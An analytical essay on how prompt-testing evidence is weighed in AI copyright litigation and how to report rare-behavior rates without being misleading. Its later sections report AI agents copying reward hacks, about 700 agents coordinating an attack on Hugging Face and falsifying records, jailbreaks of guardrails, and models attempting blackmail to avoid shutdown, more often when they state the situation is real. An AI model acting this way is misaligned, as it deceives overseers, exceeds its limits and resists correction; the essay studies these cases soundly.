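Mondaq (2018) explains the purpose of the notice by quoting Lord Justice Jacob, a former Court of Appeal judge, who worried about "litigation chemistry", in which a party adjusts the method until it gets the result it wants. The opponent of an AI experiment could use the notice to rerun the prompts, count the failures and try more ordinary wording. Watching a repetition is less conclusive for a generative model than for a chemical reaction, because the second run may differ by chance. The notice should therefore state how many times the tester will run each prompt. *Disclosure relating to experiments* (Cordery and Mumby,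 2017) describes how serving a notice can also oblige a party to hand over some of its preliminary tests.

### Simple prompts in Munich

A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court ruled in GEMA's case over nine song lyrics. Its question about prompts was much easier because GEMA had essentially asked ChatGPT for the words of well-known songs. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reproduced large parts of the lyrics.

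Simple prompts helped GEMA prove where the words came from. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held that a court can establish that a model has memorized a work by comparing the original with the output of a simple prompt. PwC's *LG München* explains that the judges ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were so long and complex. Even if a model that had never seen a song could guess each next word correctly half the time, it would get 25 words in a row right only about once in 34 million attempts. This reasoning works only if the words are not already in the prompt and the chatbot isn't reading them from a web page. If a tester pastes in the first verse, the developer can attribute at least part of the result to the prompt.

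The court also considered how simple the prompts were when deciding who was responsible. OpenAI argued that users, not the company, control what the model writes, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. The court partly agreed. An editorial headnote in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian law database, states that control can pass to a user who provokes an output, but not when the prompts are simple. The judges reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the training data and had built and operated the models, so the models, not the users, largely determined the specific words, according to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*.

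GEMA complained that the models contained the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced them. One accurate output per song was good evidence of both, so GEMA did not need to show how often anyone asked for these songs. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the decision concerned "a limited set of lyrics" and did not affect the millions of people in Germany who use its technology. That fairly describes the ruling's reach, but it doesn't answer the claim about the nine songs. The number of outputs would matter for enforcement, since the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of its order.

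The result is also tied to particular versions. JUVE Patent's *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT* reports that the parties disagreed at the hearing about whether newer versions still infringed. A tester can easily ask a new version the same questions, but the model might still contain the lyrics even if the chatbot refuses to give them out.

OpenAI appealed, according to *OpenAI challenges AI copyright ruling in Germany that backed rightsholders* (Hersey and Westphal, December 2025), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court. The question of responsibility has also reached the EU's highest court. One of the court's advisers, whose opinions are not binding, suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

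### Did The New York Times manipulate ChatGPT?

The New York Times attached to its 2023 complaint an exhibit of 100 examples in which GPT-4 reproduced long passages from its articles. The newspaper obtained them by giving the model the opening of an article and letting it continue. The complaint also described a simpler request, in which someone told ChatGPT that a paywall was blocking a Times article and asked for the first paragraph.

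OpenAI answered in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products. It said that the exhibit had taken tens of thousands of attempts to produce, that the tester had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts, and that the prompts contained parts of the articles the Times wanted the products to reproduce. "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way," its lawyers wrote. The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false". It said it had only used the first words or sentences of its articles as prompts to find out whether OpenAI had copied them.

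Even if OpenAI is right about the number of attempts, we can't calculate how often GPT-4 copied an article, because the Times chose which 100 examples to exhibit and they may not be all its successes. Out of 20,000 attempts, the success rate would be 0.5% if only those 100 had worked and 10% if another 1,900 had worked too. We also don't know how many attempts concerned articles that GPT-4 had never seen.

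The Times's best argument is that how often ChatGPT reproduces its articles doesn't matter for the claim that OpenAI copied them to train the model. A long passage that continues an article word for word is hard to explain unless the model had learned it, even if it took many attempts to get. OpenAI's objection is much stronger against the claim that readers use ChatGPT instead of subscribing, because a typical reader wouldn't start with the opening of an article and make thousands of attempts to get the rest.

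In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the claim that OpenAI had contributed to its users' infringement go ahead, without deciding how the Times had obtained its exhibit. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang later treated OpenAI's own accusation of manipulation as one reason the ChatGPT logs were relevant, since they could show whether ordinary users received copied articles without using the Times's methods.

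### Can an investigator's prompt prove that users infringe?

The music publishers suing Anthropic had a similar difficulty. They alleged that Anthropic was responsible for copyright infringement by Claude's users. This claim, called *secondary liability*, requires that someone else infringed. Anthropic objected that the examples in the complaint came from the publishers' own investigators. In March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee held that allegations about what users "might" request were insufficient. She dismissed the secondary claims but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. They did, and she let the claims proceed in October.

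One of the two arguments in Anthropic's objection is about consent. A copyright owner may copy its own work, so an investigator who asks for a copy on the owner's behalf has arguably authorized it. American courts have not always accepted this argument. In *Olan Mills v. Linn Photo* (1994), a portrait company sent an investigator to a photo lab with copyrighted pictures, and the lab copied them. A federal appeals court held that the lab had infringed, because the company had hired the investigator to detect illegal copying, not to permit it. Rights holders also can't see a developer's logs before they sue, so a test purchase may be the only way to find out what the product does.

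*Olan Mills* doesn't resolve the other argument, which is about who did the copying. The photo lab made the copies itself, so the case helps a publisher that accuses the developer of copying directly, but it doesn't show that any ordinary user received lyrics. To prove that, the publishers need real requests from the logs or, as in the Getty case, good reasons to infer that users make the same requests.

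Stability had also pleaded consent, arguing that pictures Getty's agents made for the lawsuit could not infringe. By the end of the trial, it accepted that those pictures were relevant to what users would have received, and Smith did not need to decide anything more about consent. This approach is sensible, because an output can be evidence of what the product does for other people even if the output itself is lawful.

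### Engineered screenshots of an advertising system

The same argument arises with systems that don't generate text or pictures. In November 2023 X Corp., the owner of the social network X, sued the campaign group Media Matters over an article with screenshots of major companies' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts. X did not deny that the advertisements had appeared there, but alleged that Media Matters had used an account that followed only extremists and large advertisers, and kept refreshing the page until the pairings appeared. According to X, nobody else among its more than 500 million users saw the pairings for IBM, Comcast or Oracle.

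Media Matters defended its report as truthful. Both sides could be right about the facts, since they disagree partly about whether readers would think the screenshots showed something common. If readers would think so, the group should have explained how it produced the screenshots. A federal judge in Texas let the suit proceed in August 2024.

### Which user does the prompt represent?

The AI cases turned on much the same facts about each exhibit, although the judges gave them different weight.

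| Case | Who prompted | With what | Version | Evidence about ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getty | Claimant's solicitor and expert | Captions, imitations and stock phrases | Seven, judged separately | Public posts and 10,000 real prompts |
| GEMA | Claimant | Simple requests for lyrics | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Not needed |
| The New York Times | Claimant | Mostly the openings of its articles | GPT-4 for the 100 examples | Left to the logs |
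| Concord | Claimants' investigators | Requests for lyrics | Claude | Too little in the first complaint |

The model version can be the hardest of these facts to recover later. Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples of copied photographs, which was one reason Getty dropped that part of its claim. Stability had also retired all the relevant models by December 2025. A claimant who hasn't recorded the version and saved the output may be unable to repeat the test by the time of trial.

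"Ordinary user" can mean a typical user or any real one, and the difference can decide a case. Smith asked whether at least one real person in the UK would have typed such a prompt and received a watermark. OpenAI's remark about normal people suggests a stricter test, under which a court might ignore anything most users would never do. That test would exclude people who try to read articles without paying, though a newspaper has most reason to worry about them.

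Developers still have a good reason to resist the looser test. Someone will type almost anything, so a court that accepts any conceivable prompt is in effect ignoring who the users are. It seems fairer to require the claimant to say which users a prompt represents and to offer some evidence that they exist. For a claim about teenagers, that evidence might be questions teenagers actually send. If the claim is that a criminal could misuse the model, the relevant user is a determined adversary, and the fact that most customers never try to misuse it would be no defense.

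Real prompts are the best evidence of what a group of users does. Getty could have asked Stability for a random sample of DreamStudio prompts containing "vector art" and run each one several times on every version in dispute. This would have produced a rate for a kind of prompt that people actually used, and Stability could hardly have called those prompts contrived.

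## Must a party disclose the attempts that failed?

Investigators usually try several prompts that fail before they find one that works. US courts do not generally make a party disclose the failed attempts. In the rulings so far, the duty to disclose has depended on who ran the tests and what the party wants the successful ones to prove.

### How persistence produces an exhibit

As in discovery sampling, if each attempt independently has a probability p of producing a behavior, n attempts will produce it at least once with probability:

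1 − (1 − p)^n

If the behavior occurs on 1% of attempts, a tester who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one exhibit.

| True rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A model that misbehaves 20% of the time will almost certainly produce an exhibit within 200 attempts, but so will most models that misbehave 1% of the time. The exhibit is then very weak evidence of which kind of model the court is dealing with. If the tester had made only one attempt, the worse model would have been 20 times as likely to produce it. The court therefore can't weigh the exhibit without knowing the number of attempts.

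### Why lawyers can keep failed prompts secret

Parties to a US lawsuit normally have to hand over relevant documents on request. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 makes an exception for *work product*, meaning material prepared in anticipation of litigation. The Supreme Court recognized this protection in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), a case about a lawyer's interviews with survivors of a tugboat sinking. The justices feared that lawyers would stop writing things down if their opponents could read the notes.

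The strength of the protection depends on the content. Inside Class Actions' *A Closer Look* (2026) explains that an opponent can obtain *fact work product* by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and could not get an equivalent elsewhere without undue hardship. *Opinion work product*, which includes a lawyer's mental impressions and legal theories, has almost absolute protection. A failed prompt is hard to classify because the temperature setting and the model's reply are facts, but the prompt's wording may show which theory the lawyer was testing.

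In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors alleged that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. An exhibit to their complaint contained prompts asking ChatGPT to summarize the books, along with its answers, according to Akin Gump's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*. OpenAI asked for all the authors' prompts and outputs, including those that didn't support their claims. In June 2024, Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered the authors to produce them, along with account information and records of how they had tested ChatGPT. According to Washington Legal Foundation's *Uncharted Waters* (2025), Illman treated the failed attempts as closer to facts than opinions and reasoned that nobody could replicate the tests without the original prompts and settings.

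District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín reversed the order in August 2024. eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted* (2024) reports that the judge held that the prompts contained lawyers' opinions about "how to interrogate ChatGPT" because lawyers had crafted them. OpenAI could obtain such opinions only if the lawyers' thinking was itself at issue and the need was compelling, and it had shown neither. McGuireWoods (2024) notes that the authors had given up protection for the prompts they relied on, but not for those missing from the complaint.

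The ruling is more convincing for the wording of prompts than for settings, since a temperature of 0.7 reveals very little about a legal theory. Illman's point about replication was also a weak reason to demand the failed tests, because OpenAI could repeat a successful test with only that test's prompt and settings. OpenAI did need information about the failed tests to find out how selective the exhibit was, but a count of them might have been enough.

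The protection may be weaker when no lawyer is involved. In *Memorandum* (February 2026), Rakoff ruled that a criminal defendant's own exchanges with an AI platform were not protected, because the defendant had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. An injured user who repeatedly tries to make a chatbot repeat its bad advice before hiring a lawyer might therefore have to disclose every attempt. In a civil suit, the user would have a better argument than that defendant, because Rule 26 also covers documents that a party itself prepares for litigation.

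### From examples to counts in the Concord case

The music publishers suing Anthropic produced about 4,659 pairs of prompts and outputs from their investigation of Claude, and Anthropic asked for the rest. It argued that the publishers could not claim Claude gave out lyrics easily if each success had taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts".

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen refused Anthropic's request in May 2025. She agreed with the *Tremblay* ruling that the failed prompts were work product. The publishers had waived some protection by using the successful ones, since a party can't rely on part of its work while hiding the part that would rebut it. But an appeals court decision, *United States v. Sanmina* (2020), limits such a waiver to what is necessary to cure the unfairness. The publishers had cited their prompts only as examples of infringement, and it wasn't yet clear how they would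 prove that infringement was easy or widespread. The request was also very broad. One item sought every prompt the publishers had entered, whatever its purpose, with the account, settings, date and time.

The refusal makes sense for an example, since a thousand failed attempts would not contradict it. Van Keulen left Anthropic free to ask again for specific facts once the publishers made more specific claims.

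By October, the publishers planned to show that their investigators could still obtain lyrics after Anthropic introduced its guardrails. In an order of October 12, which Concord Music Group and Anthropic quote in their joint filing later that month, van Keulen found a "limited and narrow waiver". Because the publishers meant to prove that the guardrails had failed "at least some number of times", fairness required letting Anthropic discover how many times the guardrails had worked.

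The judge ordered the publishers to provide overall figures from their investigation. For any of their own prompts that had landed in the random sample of 5 million records, she ordered three counts:

- the total number of prompt-output pairs
- the number that produced song lyrics
- the number that triggered the guardrails or otherwise failed to produce lyrics

Van Keulen did not make the publishers reveal their usernames, which Anthropic could have used to find the investigators' prompts in its own logs. She also refused to let Anthropic question a corporate representative about the investigation. Anthropic asked the district judge, Eumi Lee, to overturn the parts of the order that went against it.

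### Can counts from a keyword search mislead?

The parties soon argued about the roughly 15,000 records that Anthropic had found by searching for titles and strings of lyrics from the 499 songs then in the suit. Anthropic wanted the same three counts for the publishers' prompts in this set. The publishers had refused to rule out using the set to attack the guardrails. Anthropic argued that this set was more likely than the random sample to contain the publishers' evidence, because every record had come from a search for the disputed songs.

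The publishers replied that the 15,000 records were not a sample in any sense, so the counts would be "highly misleading" if Anthropic extrapolated from them. They said they would rely only on other people's records in the set, because they had already produced their own copies of the investigation records they planned to use. They also feared that Anthropic could use exact counts from a much smaller collection to identify their undisclosed prompts. Anthropic denied that this was possible and said the publishers were free to tell the jury that the set wasn't random.

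The publishers were right that nobody should project a rate from these records. Suppose that investigators send 400 prompts. Half ask for lyrics by song title, and half describe a song without naming it. Each half produces lyrics 50 times. A search for titles finds all 200 prompts in the first half, but a search for lyrics finds only the 50 successes in the second, because a refusal doesn't contain the song's words. Together, the searches find 100 successes in 250 attempts, or 40%, when the true rate is 100 in 400, or 25%. The error in this example favors the publishers, though they probably had a different error in mind.

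However, Anthropic could also use the counts without extrapolating from them. If 3,000 of the 15,000 records contained lyrics and the publishers' investigators had generated 2,500 of those, then only 500 would show Claude giving lyrics to anyone else. That count would be accurate however the set was assembled, because it would cover every record in the set. The publishers already had to separate their own records from other people's if they wanted to rely only on other people's.

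The fear that Anthropic could work backward to the investigators' accounts had some basis. It could have looked for accounts whose totals in the set matched all three numbers, although this would have been harder if the investigators had used several accounts. But the risk was modest compared with that of handing over usernames.

Van Keulen granted Anthropic's request within days and ordered all three counts for the 15,000 records, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen agrees with Anthropic* (2025). She also barred Anthropic from asking about the numbers in any deposition. That limit protected the lawyers' methods, but it meant Anthropic could not ask a witness how the publishers had decided what counted as lyrics.

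### When a witness says that anyone could do it

The next dispute was over the prompts. *Order re Discovery Disputes; Setting Hearing* (van Keulen, 2025) called for the complete deposition transcripts of three witnesses before a December 16 hearing. *Anthropic Seeks Music Publishers' Claude IP Testing Data* (Atkins, 2025) reported that, at the hearing, the publishers called Anthropic's request an overbroad third attempt to get past their work-product protection.

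Two days later, Anthropic won much of what it wanted. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) explains that the publishers now planned to have their investigator and employees testify that they had got past the guardrails with prompts "anyone could do". Anthropic could not test that claim with a count. To cross-examine these witnesses, it needed to compare the prompts that worked with those that didn't, and see whether the investigators had used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat a model's guardrails.

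Van Keulen therefore ordered the publishers to produce every prompt and output, successful or not, that investigators and client witnesses had submitted after the suit began. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Split decision* (2025) quotes a passage that extends the order to prompts that lawyers had drafted and given to those witnesses to use. Prompts the lawyers had not shared remained protected.

The judge treated the pre-suit investigation differently. The publishers said they would use it mainly to show that Claude was easy to use this way and that Anthropic had infringed willfully. Van Keulen decided that the wording of the failed prompts mattered less for those purposes, so Anthropic received only statistics. This distinction is debatable, because a witness who calls a prompt easy is making a claim about its wording as well as its success rate, and a count doesn't show whether the wording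 was simple.

Van Keulen also ordered the publishers to break down their counts, for both investigations and for their prompts in the random sample, into positive results, disputed results, successful uses of the guardrails and other non-infringing outputs. The parties had disagreed about outputs such as "hallucinated" lyrics, which the model had apparently made up. For instance, if 10 of 100 attempts clearly produced lyrics and another 15 were disputed, both sides could see that the success rate was between 10% and 25%. The judge reasoned that a party "supplying the numerator" must let its opponent discover the denominator.

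### Fairness and the cost of exposure

The case for disclosure is that a party can otherwise keep trying until an attempt succeeds, and so prove almost anything. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Should Anthropic get discovery of Concord Music's investigatory prompts and outputs* (2025) adds that a defendant needs the full record to detect fabricated examples and to challenge an expert's method. It also argues that failed attempts can help the developer on the merits, because a developer whose guardrails stopped most attempts looks less like a willful infringer, and a jury might award lower damages.

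The case for secrecy is also substantial. Lawyers are supposed to investigate before they accuse anyone, and a lawyer who must later reveal every failure has a reason to stop after the first success. The sequence of prompts could also show an opponent which theories the lawyer tried and abandoned. Without disclosure, the developer can still run the successful prompt a thousand times on its own model and measure the result. That is close to the "substantial equivalent" that normally defeats a demand for fact work product, if the developer has kept the old version of the model.

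But rerunning the prompt doesn't show how the tester found it. Suppose a lawyer tries 100 wordings, and one of them produces the misbehavior every time. The developer who reruns that one will measure a success rate of 100% and won't learn about the other 99. Only the party that did the search can say how many wordings it tried. Disclosing that count doesn't reveal the wordings themselves, so the objection based on legal strategy is much weaker against counts than against prompts. Lawyers might still investigate less if they have to disclose counts, but a lawyer with a reasonable explanation for many failures can give it in court.

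A party that uses its own tests to argue that a behavior is common or easy to obtain should therefore at least disclose the counts of its attempts. A party that says only "this happened once" should be able to keep those counts private, as long as it doesn't invite the jury to infer more. A party should also disclose the wording of its attempts when a witness relies on it, as the December order required.

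### What a count leaves hidden

Two testers can both report getting dangerous advice in 20 of 200 attempts after very different searches. One sends the same ordinary question 200 times. The other fails 180 times while refining a prompt, then succeeds on all of the last 20 attempts with the final version. The first result suggests that an ordinary user has a 10% chance of receiving the advice. The second suggests that ordinary users are fairly safe but that anyone who learns the final wording will get the advice nearly every time. To tell these cases apart, a court would need at least the number of different wordings and the results for each, in order.

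The reported rate also depends on when testers stop. If they always stop at the first success and report one success out of however many attempts they made, their reported rates will average about 4.7% for a behavior whose true rate is 1%. The few who succeed on the first or second attempt pull the average up. A tester who knows that the court will see the count could also raise the reported rate by repeating a prompt that already works.

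The count also depends on whether an attempt is a single prompt or a whole conversation, and on whose attempts are included. If lawyers do all the trial and error and give the investigator only the prompt that worked, the investigator can truthfully report ten successes in ten attempts. The count should therefore include the lawyers' attempts, even if the wording of those attempts stays secret.

Mayer Brown (2026) advises parties to agree early in a case whether prompts, system instructions and "iterative query logs" are open to discovery. Agreement is easier to reach before testing starts, because neither side knows yet whom the failed attempts will help.

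### Do developers and regulators have a matching duty?

A developer can select its evidence as easily as a plaintiff can. If a model fails on 1% of prompts and a company tests it with 100 prompts, the test will show no failures about 37% of the time. If the company runs five such tests, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one clean result to show a court.

Developers are more exposed to disclosure than plaintiffs in one respect. Work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation, so it doesn't ordinarily cover the safety tests that engineers run before releasing a model. Inside Class Actions warns companies that courts may order them to produce prompts and outputs that employees outside the legal department generate in the ordinary course of business. A plaintiff may therefore be able to read years of a developer's failed tests while keeping its own lawyers' failed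 prompts secret. Developers can fairly object to this imbalance, although they start with far more information about the model.

Tests that a developer's lawyers commission for a lawsuit are harder for the other side to obtain. Under Rule 26, an expert witness's report must disclose the facts or data that the expert *considered*. In a copyright case against Meta, Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) refused to order production of interview notes because Meta's expert had not considered them. A company might use the same reasoning to withhold unfavorable tests that its expert never saw. Before relying on a favorable test, a judge should ask the expert who chose it and whether the company ran others.

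A federal court went further in May 2026, ordering a plaintiff to produce the AI prompts its expert had used to analyze documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). The expert was not using the prompts to test a model. By early June, the district court had put the order on hold while it considered an objection.

In civil cases, regulators also have no general duty to disclose failed attempts, and their lawyers can claim work-product protection. But under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), criminal prosecutors must give the defense material evidence that favors the accused. A civil regulator that seeks millions of dollars in penalties based on its own tests should do something similar by voluntarily reporting all its attempts. It has less reason than a private plaintiff to keep them secret, since its job is to enforce the law accurately,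 not just to win.

Outside court, the EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a matching duty on developers. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document their adversarial testing, and Annex XI requires a detailed description of their evaluation methods and results. Neither expressly requires the number of attempts or a list of abandoned tests. A regulator that receives a report of no failures in 100 prompts should therefore ask how many other tests the company ran on the same version, and what the results were.

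## How can a worst case be reported without being mistaken for a rate?

Even with a full count of attempts, a lawyer could truthfully give a jury either of two very different figures. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes public contests in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. The attacks had a 100% success rate, yet only about one conversation in 25 produced a violation. The 100% can't be a share of conversations, so it presumably means that every agent broke its rules at least once.

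A worst-case result like the 100% depends on the test conditions and the testers' effort, so a court needs to know how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, what access they had, and how they chose and revised their scenarios. It also needs to know which version of the model they tested and what safeguards it had.

Gray Swan, the security company that runs the contests, supplied much of this for one it held with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in spring 2025. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 successful breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models produce 44 harmful behaviors, without knowing which model they were attacking.

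### How effort makes a rare behavior likely

A behavior with probability p = 0.1% per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in k = 1,000 independent attempts, using the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In the 2025 contest, the average model faced more than 80,000 attempts. If those attempts were independent, even a model that failed once in 10,000 attempts would almost certainly have failed at least once. A 100% success rate, meaning that every model failed at least once, therefore doesn't distinguish a fragile model from a fairly robust one. It would be more useful to report how many attempts testers needed to break each model, such as 30 for one and 9,000 for another.

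### Why attempts are often not independent

An average rate of 0.1% can describe very different models. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts works 0.1% of the time. A tester who picks one and sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of success. Now suppose that one prompt always works and the other 999 never do. The average is still 0.1%, but a tester who picks one at random has only a 0.1% chance of success, however many times they send it. A tester who tries each prompt once is certain to succeed.

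Testers also learn which approaches work. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in December 2026, gives figures for a contest held the month before. Participants sent about 5.7 million messages and made 157,308 breaks, a rate of 2.8% per message. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants made any breaks, and those who did averaged 133. Some were probably more skilled than others, and anyone who found an approach that worked could use it again. The 2.8% is therefore a poor guide to what one determined expert could do.

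AI agents can also copy each other's cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the cheat they saw had been accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

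Copying affects the number of failures more than the chance of seeing any. Suppose 200 agents work one after another. Each has a 1% chance of cheating on its own and copies any cheat it has seen. The chance that at least one agent cheats is still 87%, the same as for independent agents, because there is nothing to copy before the first cheat. But independent agents would produce two cheats on average, whereas if the 50th of these agents is the first to cheat, all 151 agents from that one on will cheat. Presenting those 151 as separate discoveries of the same fault would be misleading, so an expert should also report how many groups of agents the test included and how many of those groups cheated.

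### One attack or 700 attackers?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raises this problem of counting. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit known software flaws, and had intended to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. The share that joined depends on the denominator:

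| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|
| All agents launched | Tens of thousands | A few percent at most |
| Agents that used the message board | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Agents on the board at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |

The last row is evidence of what agents do once others around them have begun an attack. Even the first row doesn't give the chance that an agent working alone would attack, because the agents found and encouraged each other. Counting by attack gives one event, which is enough to prove that such an attack can happen but not to estimate how often.

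OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR's investigators couldn't use it to determine what share of agents took part. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts that contained traces of the message board, whether or not the agent went on to attack. This gave METR a population in which it could count the agents that attacked.

To check its collection of transcripts for gaps, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to a transcript. It concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. A sample of 100 can't show much more than that, because even if METR had traced every message, the upper bound on the share from agents outside the collection would still be 3% by the rule of three.

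The transcripts can't show how agents behaved if they never used the board. They also can't show which model's agents were more likely, once launched, to join an attack, because that would require the number of agents launched on each model. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the attackers and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Among agents that reached the board, GPT-5.6 Sol supplied about 10% of the matching transcripts but only 5% of the attackers, so its agents joined roughly half as often.

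METR discloses that its staff relied on AI agents to read most of the material and found that those agents made mistakes. It also reports that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that the agents under investigation had falsified. This count is a minimum because METR found other cases that its automated check had missed.

The conditions of the test matter as much as the counts. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. OpenAI had deliberately turned off GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity filters. The company could fairly argue that its customers' agents don't normally work under such conditions. But that doesn't answer a claim that the test itself was unsafe, since the agents reached another company's servers.

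### Forecasting from a small test

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts before release and receive billions afterward. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate what the larger number will bring, even if no answer in the small test was harmful. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect test prompts of the kind the model will receive after release.
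2. Measure each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behavior. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still have a probability of 0.01%.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and measure how quickly they rise toward the top of the set.
4. Extend that trend to the number of prompts expected after release.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. It is a forecast of the worst prompt among n. Based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, the researchers assume that for large n:

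−ln Q(n) = C / n^c

C and c are constants estimated from the test. Under the equation, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor, which is 0.75 in this invented example. The first two rows are measurements and the other three are forecasts.

| Prompts (n) | −ln Q(n) | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
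| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

The worst of the 1,000 test prompts would produce the behavior once in 1,000 answers, while the worst of a million prompts would produce it about once in 18 answers.

The chance that at least one of n different prompts produces the behavior, if the model answers each once, is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This becomes the formula for repeated attempts if every prompt has the same probability of producing the behavior. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to produce it.

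The main tests of the method used AI-written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across a wider range of settings, including tests with only 100 prompts, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were that close. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts of the total risk from 1,000 prompts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20.

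This accuracy could be good enough for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, because the difference between one failure in a million and one in a thousand is much larger than the likely error. But a forecast this rough would be a poor basis for penalties. If a forecast of 600 violations is right only to within a factor of ten, the true number could be from 60 to 6,000. At California's maximum of $2,500 per violation, the maximum total penalty could be from $150,000 to $15 million.

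The forecasts also assume that prompts after release resemble the test prompts and that users do not adjust their prompts in response to the model's answers, although determined adversaries do. The researchers checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of prompts extends the trend well beyond their evidence. Most of their experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful text, which takes less computation to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer but may not match it.

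A developer can make the first assumption more realistic by taking its test prompts from real traffic, as OpenAI did in its 2026 deployment simulations. A plaintiff who cites such a forecast should have to show that the prompts resemble the use at issue.

A deliberate search for failures avoids this extrapolation, but Jones and colleagues note that it can find behavior too rare to occur in practice and can miss other failures by looking in the wrong place. A developer can therefore argue that the behavior a plaintiff demonstrated is too rare to matter, and a plaintiff can argue that a developer's test found no failures because it looked in the wrong place.

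### When a scenario is built to produce the behavior

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested 16 models in invented workplaces. In the best-known scenario, an AI agent with access to a company's email discovers that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

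*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a survey that used the study's summary as reading material, reproduces two main statements from that summary. The first is that models from every major provider Anthropic tested showed at least some willingness to engage in such behavior. The second is that Anthropic knew of no case in real use, involving its own models or anyone else's.

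These statements are compatible because the 96% is conditional on the scenario. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such a situation arises:

P(blackmail) = P(situation) × P(blackmail in that situation)

Suppose that one workplace session in 10 million resembles the scenario. A model that attempts blackmail in 96% of those sessions, and in no others, would do so in about one session in 10.4 million. Nobody has measured how often such sessions occur, so the study can't support any estimate of the rate of blackmail attempts in ordinary use.

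The 100 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%, but only for further runs of the same scenario. To learn how models respond to threats of replacement in general, researchers would need many scenarios, chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they produce blackmail. If researchers write 50 scenarios and only one produces blackmail, they should report the other 49 along with the 96%. Anthropic acknowledged that its prompts placed many important facts side by side, which may have made blackmail an unusually obvious option.

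However, an artificial scenario doesn't necessarily exaggerate the danger. In another of the study's experiments, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was being tested. A model's statement may not reveal what determined its behavior, but the difference is a reason to doubt a developer who says that a model would behave better outside the laboratory.

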